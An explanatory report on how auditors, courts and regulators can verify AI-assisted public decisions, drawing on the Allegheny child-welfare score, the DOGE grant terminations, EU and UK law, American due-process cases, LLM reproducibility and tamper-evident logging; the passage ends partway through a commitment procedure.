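# Auditing AI decisions in government: what inputs, outputs and explanations can verify about reasoning that is not fully visible

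## What there is to verify when AI makes or shapes a public decision

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort people's cases and sometimes to decide them. Child-welfare offices use it to score reports of neglect, benefits agencies use it to compute who qualifies, and officials have asked a chatbot which research grants to cancel. Courts, legislators and public auditors then have to establish whether these decisions were sound. They could check older kinds of decisions by reading the file and questioning the official, but with many AI systems, part of the decision depends on a calculation that nobody can read in full, so they have to rely on what they can see.

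How much remains visible depends on the type of AI system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five kinds, distinguished by technical differences that change what citizens, officials or auditors can do.

| Kind of system | Where its rules come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write them | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefits eligibility |
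| Glass-box | The system learns them from data, and an expert can still read them | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare risk score |
| Black-box | The system learns them from data, in a form that even experts cannot follow | Amazon's abandoned model for screening job applicants |
| General-purpose | An outside company usually trains a broad model, and the agency adapts it to a task | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
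| Agentic | A general-purpose model takes a series of actions, using other software | Estonia's Bürokratt, a citizen-service assistant still in development |

General-purpose and agentic systems are also black-box systems, so the most important distinction for an auditor is between glass-box and black-box systems. Readable rules can still be bad. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which anyone can understand but which may exclude women on maternity leave. Researchers easily lose track of these differences. Of 91 widely cited papers on AI in government, 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

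### Audit and auditability

In an audit, someone with no stake in the result checks a system or decision against a stated standard and reports what they find. Without a standard, the auditor can only offer an opinion. Auditors need to be independent partly so that others will trust their findings. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend to distrust an organisation's internal audits, in part because organisations rarely publish the results.

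*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns AI companies rather than public agencies, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. An audit may do both, and audits vary in rigour. A light audit accepts many of the organisation's statements without checking them, while the most demanding kind is meant to rule out deception as well as error.

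Auditability is the degree to which a decision leaves enough evidence for such a check to reach a justified finding. People often confuse it with transparency and explainability. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean that information about a system's design, data and use is available, and "explainability" to mean that people can understand how the system works. An agency that published its entire source code but kept no log of which version handled which case would be transparent, but its individual decisions would be nearly impossible to audit. If another agency ran a model that no one understands but stored every input, output and version number, an auditor could still check a good deal.

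### A score that an auditor can read

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its screening tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, and the tool supplies a risk score from 1 to 20. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, set out how version 2 produced that number. (The county has since moved to a later version.)

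The developers began with 451 variables from county records, such as earlier referrals, jail stays and the ages of the people involved. A statistical method called LASSO, which pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, kept 126 of them. The model multiplies each variable *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years:

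*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₂₆*x*₁₂₆))

where *b* is a constant. The tool then places each child in one of twenty bands, each covering 5% of the cases in the development data, and shows the screener the highest score among the children on the referral. Under the policy that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 makes investigation the default, which a supervisor can override.

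The county provides the weights on request. Anyone who has them and a family's record can recalculate the score and see exactly which entries raised it.

The developers also tried two methods that are not readable in this way: a random forest of 500 decision trees and a boosted model of 1,000 linked trees. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen case that ended in removal above a randomly chosen case that did not, where guessing would score 50%. The readable model scored 75.97%, the random forest 76.34% and the boosted trees 75.83%. Giving up readability would therefore have improved the ranking very little, if at all, and Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that linked trees are hard to debug once in service. With images or free text, however, simple models often do much worse, which is one reason agencies buy less readable ones.

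### Why a model can be opaque

A model is opaque when the person checking it cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because the process is secret, too complex, or both. Secrecy can hide even simple arithmetic. The Allegheny formula would be opaque to outsiders if the county had refused to release its 126 weights. With a complex model such as a large neural network, an auditor may have every number inside it and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

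A reader's lack of training can have much the same effect. In Allegheny County, the weights used to calculate the score were available on request. But according to interviews summarised by the county's Department of Human Services, the screeners who used the score every day did not know which data went into it or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly altered data to work it out.

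These obstacles need different remedies. A contract clause or a court order can end secrecy, and an expert can stand in for an untrained reader. Neither removes complexity, which causes most of the difficulty in auditing AI decisions.

### What the auditor holds

Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run experiments on the model's weights and internal activity. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. "Black box" can also describe a model that is hard to understand, whatever access the auditor has, so an auditor might have only black-box access to a simple formula or full white-box access to a network they still can't explain.

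*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit of an AI system needs, since it yields concrete evidence about that particular system. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all and the auditor's choice of queries influences the findings. Both can be right, since the access needed to begin an audit may not be enough to reach a firm conclusion.

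An auditor of a public decision usually has the inputs, the outputs and some explanation. The explanation may be a calculation of how much each input contributed, a language model's own account of its answer, or the text the model wrote while working towards that answer.

A recent American case involved inputs, outputs and explanations. In April 2025 more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, ended abruptly. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit attached to the White House, had chosen them, as Judge McMahon (2026) recounts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. One DOGE employee gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. The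 American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists among the exhibits a spreadsheet covering 1,162 grants. The description was the input, a yes or no was the output, and a brief comment was the explanation. For a history of how the plastics industry reshaped city building codes, the output was yes, and the explanation restated that the industry had influenced municipal officials and added the tag "#DEI".

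### Five questions

What would it take to verify a decision like that one? The task divides into five questions, which need different evidence.

The question of *record* is which version of which system processed which input, and with which instructions. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the grant terminations. None mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT, so the official record gave auditors no sign that an AI system had been used. Their use became known only after the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

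*Behaviour* is how outputs respond to inputs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, obtained Allegheny's weights and case data. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes people in the data who matched on every feature but one: whether the alleged perpetrator had any history with the county's behavioural-health services. Those with the history scored between 0 and 3 points higher on the 20-point scale. The effect can vary although the weight is fixed, because adding the same amount moves some cases into a higher band and leaves others in the same one.

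The *results* question is how often the system is right, and for whom. Of the referrals that the chosen Allegheny model would flag as high-risk, 43% involved a child who was in foster care or another placement within two years, according to the text of the methodology, though its table puts the figure at 47.6%. The model did somewhat better on the ranking measure for non-Black children (77.4%) than for Black children (74.4%).

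Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool's score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, but the model was trained to predict removal from the home, which is a decision by the authorities. Vaithianathan and colleagues recognized this problem and compared the scores with hospital records. The odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high for high-risk referrals as for the rest. As a control, they looked at cancer, which a neglect score should not predict, and reported no strong link. That holds for all children together, but for non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, not far below the 1.89 for injury in the same group. The hospital check is therefore less reassuring than the developers suggest.

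*Reasons* are what drove this particular output. A faithful explanation reports them rather than just sounding plausible. One version of the letter that NEH grantees received cited the agency's priorities and an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. It did not mention DEI, the keyword lists or ChatGPT, all of which had played a part in the selection. A grantee who rebutted every point in the letter would not have addressed the actual reasons for the selection.

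The last thing to verify is *justification*, or whether the reasons are acceptable. Allegheny's model counted contact with the juvenile probation system, and 69% of the households with such contact included a Black member. When the ACLU researchers retrained the model without the probation data, its score on the ranking measure fell from 0.739 to 0.737. They conclude that including such data is a policy choice. The small drop supports this, at least in the sense that accuracy alone cannot settle whether a family's past contact with probation should count against it. Someone has to make that judgment, and inspecting the model's weights cannot replace it.

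### Why one answer does not supply the next

A good answer to one question does not answer the others. A complete log of the plastics query would show the input and output, but not whether the answer would have been reversed had the prompt defined DEI. The matched cases in Allegheny show that a behavioural-health record raises the score, but they do not show whether the children in those households face more danger.

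A model can also be accurate for a bad reason. The first version of the Allegheny tool included a second model, which predicted whether a child would be referred again after the county declined to investigate a referral. High scores could reflect a custody dispute, in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. Such a prediction may well come true but has little to do with abuse. The developers dropped the model partly for this reason and partly because it tended to over-represent Black children. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem, since the model was predicting new referrals, as it was trained to do.

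A reason can be true and still unlawful. The DOGE employee kept a list of "Detection Codes" for picking out grants, with entries such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants". The list is very strong evidence of what the staff were looking for, but it did not help the government's case. McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports the judge's finding that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. Pointing to the software did not help either. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, from the law firm Feldesman, quotes the court's statement that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor licenses it.

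Even when a model is fully readable, an auditor still needs a record of the scores its users actually saw. During the Allegheny tool's first year, a technical fault caused some screeners to see wrong scores. An auditor who relied on the published formula would have misjudged what those screeners saw, even if the formula was correct in every detail.

### The benefits office

Allegheny and the humanities grants each leave out some part of the problem, so the following case is invented to include every part. The office and its numbers are fictional.

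A city benefits office receives 40,000 applications a year. A risk model computes a score for each application from 30 features, such as declared income, rent and household size. Based on the scores, the office sends 4,000 applications to investigation. A language model drafts a letter giving each of these applicants the reasons, and an official signs it. The office's staff cannot follow how the risk model combines the features, and no one can fully follow how the language model produces the letters.

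Suppose one applicant's letter gives a mismatch between income and rent as the reason. An auditor would first need to know which version of the risk model scored the application and whether it used the figures the applicant supplied. Whether a lower rent would have changed the score is a question about the model's behaviour. Results are harder to establish because the office can count how many of the 4,000 investigations found something wrong, but has no such count for the 36,000 applications it never investigated.

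One model produced the score and another wrote the explanation in the letter, and nothing guarantees that the second model had any information about what determined the score. Even if the mismatch did determine it, the auditor must still ask whether the city may investigate people on that ground, which depends on the law and on the standard that the office has agreed to meet.

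## What the law requires an explanation to show

An auditor cannot test compliance with a law that promises people "meaningful information" about an automated decision until someone has settled what would violate it. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

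For automated decisions based on a contract or on consent, the GDPR explicitly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a chance to contest the decision. A public agency will usually rely on an authorising law instead. The GDPR requires that law to contain "suitable measures" but doesn't spell out the same minimum, so the auditor has to read the law to find out what the measures are.

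### The phone contract

A mobile operator in Austria turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm still supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the ruling, declined to do so because it thought the firm had done enough.

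CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court. The court noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, so it was hard to see how it could explain why she lost a €10 contract because of the real assessment.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the firm would also have to supply other people's results under the same rule. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, puts the number at 25 or more comparable cases. These cases strengthen the check because it is much harder to invent a formula that yields the right scores for 25 other people as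 well as CK than one that yields only CK's.

### What "actually applied" adds

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a complex calculation is no excuse for not giving one.

The court reasoned that disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible, and a person who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot contest them. The affected person therefore needs something different from what an auditor needs. Allegheny County's 126 weights are excellent audit evidence, but under this ruling, giving them to a parent would not count as an explanation.

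The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a clear, sensible account of a calculation that never took place would not be enough. The court's treatment of CK's case supports this reading. If the Vienna court confirmed that her real profile differed from the result the firm had reported to her, the firm would have to explain the difference and how it had reached the real profile.

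The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must be full enough for the person to determine whether it is faithful, meaning that the decision was really based on the information given. Richard de la Tour would have answered yes. In his view, CK should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question together with two others, and it neither adopted nor rejected the causal-link test. A national court might still adopt the test, but an auditor who wants to apply it cannot cite the judgment as authority. The court discussed checking accuracy only for the personal data, which people may verify under the opening words of Article 15(1). This check would reveal much less, because CK could confirm that the firm had her correct date of birth without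 learning whether that date had counted against her.

CK's case shows that catching a false explanation can depend heavily on luck. The Vienna court became suspicious because the explanation contradicted the outcome. If the firm had instead told her that frequent changes of address had lowered her score, the explanation would have fitted the refusal, and she would have had no reason to doubt it, even if her address had played no part. Comparing an explanation with the outcome can expose a false explanation only when the two conflict.

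### Explaining by changed data

The judgment contains one suggestion that an auditor can use. The Court of Justice said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A statement such as "With two more years at the same address, you would have passed" is easy to understand, and an auditor with black-box access can check whether it is true by submitting the changed data to the same version of the model.

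CK had no such access, so she would still have needed a regulator or a court to run the test for her. Even a true counterfactual describes the model's behaviour and only partly covers its reasons. In a model with many inputs, a change to any of several might have reversed the result, and the organisation can choose to mention the least embarrassing one. If a score lies just beyond the cut-off, a change to even a trivial input can reverse the result.

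### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was trade secrecy. The court ruled that an organisation which believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also held that the GDPR rules out laws like Austria's, which as a rule denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

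The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court should use the confidential material to check that the explanation was accurate. The ruling covers only how much access to grant. Still, an authority that holds both the algorithm and the explanation can compare them, and the GDPR already empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its work. This comparison is the closest thing to a verification procedure in the case, but it depends on the authority having the staff and willingness to do it, and CK would have to trust the authority's finding.

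National courts have begun to apply the judgment. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation. If a public agency buys its model from a supplier and the contract does not give it access to the formula, it will have nothing to hand to the authority.

### Decisions that a person signs

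The GDPR guarantees this explanation for decisions based solely on automated processing, but a person signs most government decisions. A signature does not necessarily exempt a decision from this rule. According to Rijo, European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

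The Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The decision dates from 17 August, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, written after reviewing the decision for Reuters, although the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* is dated 8 October 2026. Uber's software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

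Uber has appealed, so the finding is not final. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. A policy is weak evidence that a person looked at these particular accounts before the software blocked them, and only records of the individual cases can show that.

### The AI Act: a log and an explanation

The EU's AI Act attaches its own duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists such systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

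Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person takes with the system's help. The organisation must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" (European Commission, *Article 86*) and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It should therefore be most useful where the involvement of a human decision-maker takes the case outside the GDPR rule.

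The wording of Article 86 is looser than the court's. "The model flagged your file and an official reviewed it" describes the system's role but not why the model flagged the file. Whether the "main elements of the decision" include the model's reasons is open to argument. The European consumer organisation BEUC thinks they should. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for the specific data and an account of how the system used them to reach the outcome. That reading is reasonable because people need this information to contest a decision, but no ruling yet requires an agency to adopt it.

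Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. The article does not explicitly require a benefits model's log to include the applicant's data or the model's version number.

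The Act's detailed list of what logs must record, which includes input data and the names of human overseers, applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Some guides, including BAUER GROUP's compliance page *Record-Keeping*, instead present these items as part of the minimum for high-risk systems in general. The page correctly gives six months as the minimum time an organisation using a system must keep its logs, but an appeal against a benefits decision can easily take longer.

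Software logs may also miss how people and the system interact in reaching a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI decide together, recording inputs, outputs, versions and errors does not meet Article 12's purpose, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. This stretches the legal text somewhat, but it is sound advice for an agency, since the Uber dispute depends on just this kind of missing evidence.

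### When these duties apply

In 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, Article 12 applies to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027. If a system was in service before that date and its design has not changed significantly since, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The amendment did not postpone this part of the Act, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant can argue that being listed in Annex III is enough, and an agency can answer that no system is legally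 high-risk yet. Until a court decides, an auditor should record which reading the agency has adopted and why.

Auditors also lack most of the technical standards that the Act relies on to turn its general duties into detailed requirements. Delays in producing these standards were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. For now, an auditor who needs a stated standard for logging will have to agree on one with the agency.

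### The British safeguards

The United Kingdom has relaxed the restriction that the EU places on automated decisions. Rijo notes that Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records.

Article 22C sets out safeguards for decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved. The organisation must give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

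An auditor can test most of these requirements by following a complaint through the office and checking whether the applicant was told about the decision, had a working way to object, and had the result reviewed by someone with the power to change it. The duty to inform is harder to test, because Article 22C does not itself require the information to match the calculation. An agency could run a prompt appeals process and still give applicants an explanation unrelated to the score.

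### Two American answers to secret scores

American courts have approached the problem through due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Two well-known cases came out very differently.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the use of scores that could get them dismissed. A private company, SAS, computed the scores from pupils' test results and kept its equations and source code secret, even from the school district. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own from the information they had. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's. The federal court in Texas let the due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The court reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible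 with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy that relies on it rather than disclose the algorithm. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence. Before sentencing him, the judge had received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker would not disclose how it weighted the factors, and Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy. The court said it was enough that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used to calculate the scores, provided that judges received written warnings about the tool's limits and gave other reasons that independently supported the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote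 separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

The cases differ in ways that partly explain the results. The Houston scores could be decisive, whereas the Wisconsin court insisted that a COMPAS score must not be. The Houston case also ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed the Texas court's reasoning. Even so, the courts disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court focused on the inputs, while the Texas court was concerned with the calculation. An auditor should prefer the Texas court's approach, because correct inputs don't protect against a wrong formula or a programming error. The warnings in *Loomis* are a poor substitute for checking the calculation, because knowing that a tool may be unreliable in general doesn't help a judge decide whether it was wrong about a particular defendant.

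### From the duties to a test

The table sorts these duties by the question to which each mainly belongs.

| Duty | Question | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, opening words of Article 15(1) | Record | Whether the personal data behind the decision were correct |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Reasons | Whether the explanation matches the procedure actually applied |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Record and justification | Whether a person really weighed the case and, if not, what law allowed that |
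| AI Act, Article 12 | Record | Whether the system logs events automatically |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | Whether the explanation covers the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Justification | Whether the person could learn of the decision, object and get a human to reconsider |
| Due process in *Houston* | Record and behaviour | Whether the person could confirm that the score was right |
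| Due process in *Loomis* | Results and justification | Whether the judge received the warnings and had independent reasons |

Among these requirements, only the *Loomis* warnings touch on results, meaning how well a tool works and for whom. An agency could therefore meet every European duty in the table with a faithful explanation of a model that is usually wrong.

Now take the letter from the benefits office, which tells an applicant that a mismatch between income and rent led to the investigation. Suppose that the office is in the EU and that its official signs whatever the risk model selects, so that the duty to explain what was "actually applied" plausibly covers the case. (The office might reply that an investigation is too minor to count as a significant effect. If it delays the rent money for months, that reply is weak.)

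An auditor can judge whether the letter is concise and intelligible by reading it, and a letter from a language model will usually pass. To test whether it is faithful, the auditor can first check the stored input to confirm that the risk model received the same income and rent figures that the letter relies on. The auditor can then change the rent to one that fits the income, leave the other 29 features alone, and run the same version of the model again. If the application drops out of the 4,000, the rent figure made a difference. If it stays in, the letter may be false, or the other features may have been enough to keep the score high. If the office investigates the 4,000 highest scores rather than every score above a fixed line, the auditor also needs the other applicants' scores, which is a smaller version of the Houston teachers' problem.

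The auditor should also find out what the language model received before it wrote the letter. If the office gave it only the application form and the fact that the risk model had selected the case, the letter could still give the right reason, since high rent on a low income is an obvious thing to mention. But the office would have no grounds for telling the applicant that this was the reason, and the auditor should expect other letters from the same process to be wrong.

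## Keeping a record that lets the decision be rerun

An auditor can rerun the benefits office's risk model with a lower rent only if the office kept the figures the model received and the version of the model that scored them. The office has to save both when it makes the decision, because a year later it may have replaced the model and corrected the applicant's file. The EU's AI Act does not specify either item, so the office has to work out for itself what to store.

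### One applicant's log entry

For example, an applicant declares an income of €1,400 a month and a rent of €1,150, and the office's letter gives the mismatch between them as the reason for the investigation. The risk model scores applications from 0 to 1, and the office investigates all those above 0.80, a threshold it chose so that about a tenth of applications would exceed it. An auditor could rerun both the score and the letter from the following entry.

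| What the office stores | This applicant's entry | What an auditor could not check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the risk model received it | 30 numbers, including income 1,400 and rent 1,150 | Whether the office's software altered the applicant's answers before scoring |
| Risk model version | Version 7, with the code that prepares its input | Whether a different rent would have changed the score |
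| Score and cut-off | 0.83 against 0.80 | Whether a rerun gives the original result |
| Language model version | The exact weights and the precision of its arithmetic | Whether this model would write such a letter |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 5521 | Whether a different letter on a rerun points to tampering or to chance |
| Full prompt | The office's instructions, the application form and the words "selected for investigation" | Whether the language model knew anything about the score |
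| Retrieved documents | The city's guidance on housing costs, as it read that day | Whether the letter misstated the guidance or the city changed it later |
| Tool calls | A query for the average rent in the district, and the reply, €780 | Whether a wrong figure came from the model or from the database |
| Output | The draft letter | Which sentences the model wrote |
| Human change | The official deleted one sentence and signed | Who was responsible for the final wording |

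The first row holds the model's input rather than the applicant's form because the software can introduce errors when it turns one into the other. If the applicant had entered a weekly rent and the software had passed it on as a monthly rent, the form would look correct but the score would be wrong.

The name of a hosted language model does not identify its version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider can do without changing the name: send requests to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights at lower precision, drop part of the input, or return a saved answer to a similar request. Some systems change without a new release. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) points out that a system that keeps learning may update its rule after every case, so the rule an agency discloses is already out of date. The log for such a system has to identify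 the state of the model at each decision.

The stored prompt also shows that the letter's reason was not based on the score. The prompt contained neither the score nor the features that had raised it, so the language model could only generate a reason from the form.

### Why the same prompt can give a different letter

The risk model should return 0.83 again when the auditor gives it the same 30 numbers. The language model may write a different letter from the same prompt, and an auditor who does not expect this could mistake ordinary variation for tampering.

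A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then makes a weighted random choice that depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software should always take the most likely token, so the answer should never vary. At higher temperatures, the answer varies by design. The software generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so an auditor who has the seed can reproduce them.

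Even then, the letters may differ, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result down to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model does a vast number of such additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of variation at temperature zero, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). An agency that uses a hosted model cannot recreate the other customers' requests.

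Most of these differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the letter follows from that choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several types of GPU, the processors that run these models. It was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that answers yes or no about an applicant is therefore least repeatable in the cases where it is least certain. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

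An agency can remove this variation. A seed fixes the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the rounding requires a separate remedy, software whose calculations come out the same whatever else the server is processing. Such software tends to run more slowly. LLM-42 enforces exact repetition only for the requests that need it, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. That would suit a public body, which needs repeatable letters to applicants much more than repeatable help with internal emails.

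If exact repetition is impossible, the auditor can still measure the variation by running the stored prompt 100 times. If 98 of the letters cite the mismatch between income and rent, the original letter was typical. If only 50 do, chance largely determined which reason this applicant received, and the auditor should report that. Methods such as *DiFR* (2025) allow closer comparisons by verifying a model's output while allowing for small numerical differences. Song considers such methods effective when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the seed, but customers of a closed commercial model never have all three.

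Randomness also makes cheating easier. Kroll and colleagues note that any result a random process could have produced looks legitimate, and that a computer can repeat the process thousands of times until its operator likes the result. An official could regenerate a letter until the letter gave a safer reason, and log only the last attempt. To prevent this, the office could derive each seed from values outside its control, such as the applicant's national identity number combined with a random number from an independent body.

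### When an update amounts to a new system

A complete log entry still would not show whether the office tested version 7 before using it, or why it stopped using version 6. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies document this in a Model and System Dossier. The Dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file that a court examines when someone challenges an agency's action.

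The Dossier would describe the system's role, including how much discretion human reviewers have and whether they use it. It would cover the training data, the system's performance for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and plans for monitoring it. The agency would list the explanations the system can produce and their known limitations, and name the officials responsible. If a supplier kept something secret, the agency would have to say what was missing and why. A change log would record every retraining, new data source and change in how the agency prepares inputs or handles outputs. Low-stakes systems would need less documentation.

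Caputo would also require an agency that makes a *material* change to a model to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact. Whether a change is material would depend on factors such as how it affects outcomes, the reasons behind them and particular groups, and whether it alters the model's basic architecture. This is less than the usual American procedure for making rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal and invites comments. But Caputo also argues that an agency that materially alters the standard it applies has amended its rule and should follow the ordinary procedure for amendments. Caputo does not specify exactly when notice is no longer enough, and agencies and challengers would probably disagree about it.

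Stored inputs let an agency test for a material change before it happens. Suppose the benefits office wants to move to version 8. It runs last year's 40,000 stored inputs through the new version and sets the cut-off so that it again selects 4,000 people. If only 2,900 of them are the same, the new version would select 1,100 people for investigation whom the old one passed over. A test of the overall selection rate alone would miss this. Caputo would have agencies define their thresholds for a material change in advance. This is wise, because an office that had already seen the result would be tempted to pick a threshold that lets version 8 pass.

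An agency that kept such records, tested its systems and obtained independent verification would receive what Caputo calls "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable unless a challenger found a specific flaw. The risk is that agencies fill in Dossiers that nobody tests. Caputo accepts that courts cannot tell whether the documents are accurate, so the scheme depends on capable auditors. Caputo also concedes that it fails if auditing costs rise in step with the systems' complexity.

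### Sealing the record with a commitment

An auditor who relies on a log must also trust that nobody has altered it. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary computer files, which someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened. A *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, makes such rewriting detectable. The benefits office could commit to version 7 of its risk model in four steps.

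1. The office generates a long random number *r*, called the opening key, and keeps it secret.
2. It puts *r* and the model file *M* through a hash function *H*, a public formula that turns any amount of data into a short string. The result is the commitment, *c* = *H*(*r*, *M*).
3. It publishes *c* in a dated place, such as the city's official gazette, before it scores any applications.
4. If a dispute arises, it gives *r* and *M* to the auditor, who computes *H*(*r*, *M*) and compares the result with the published *c*.

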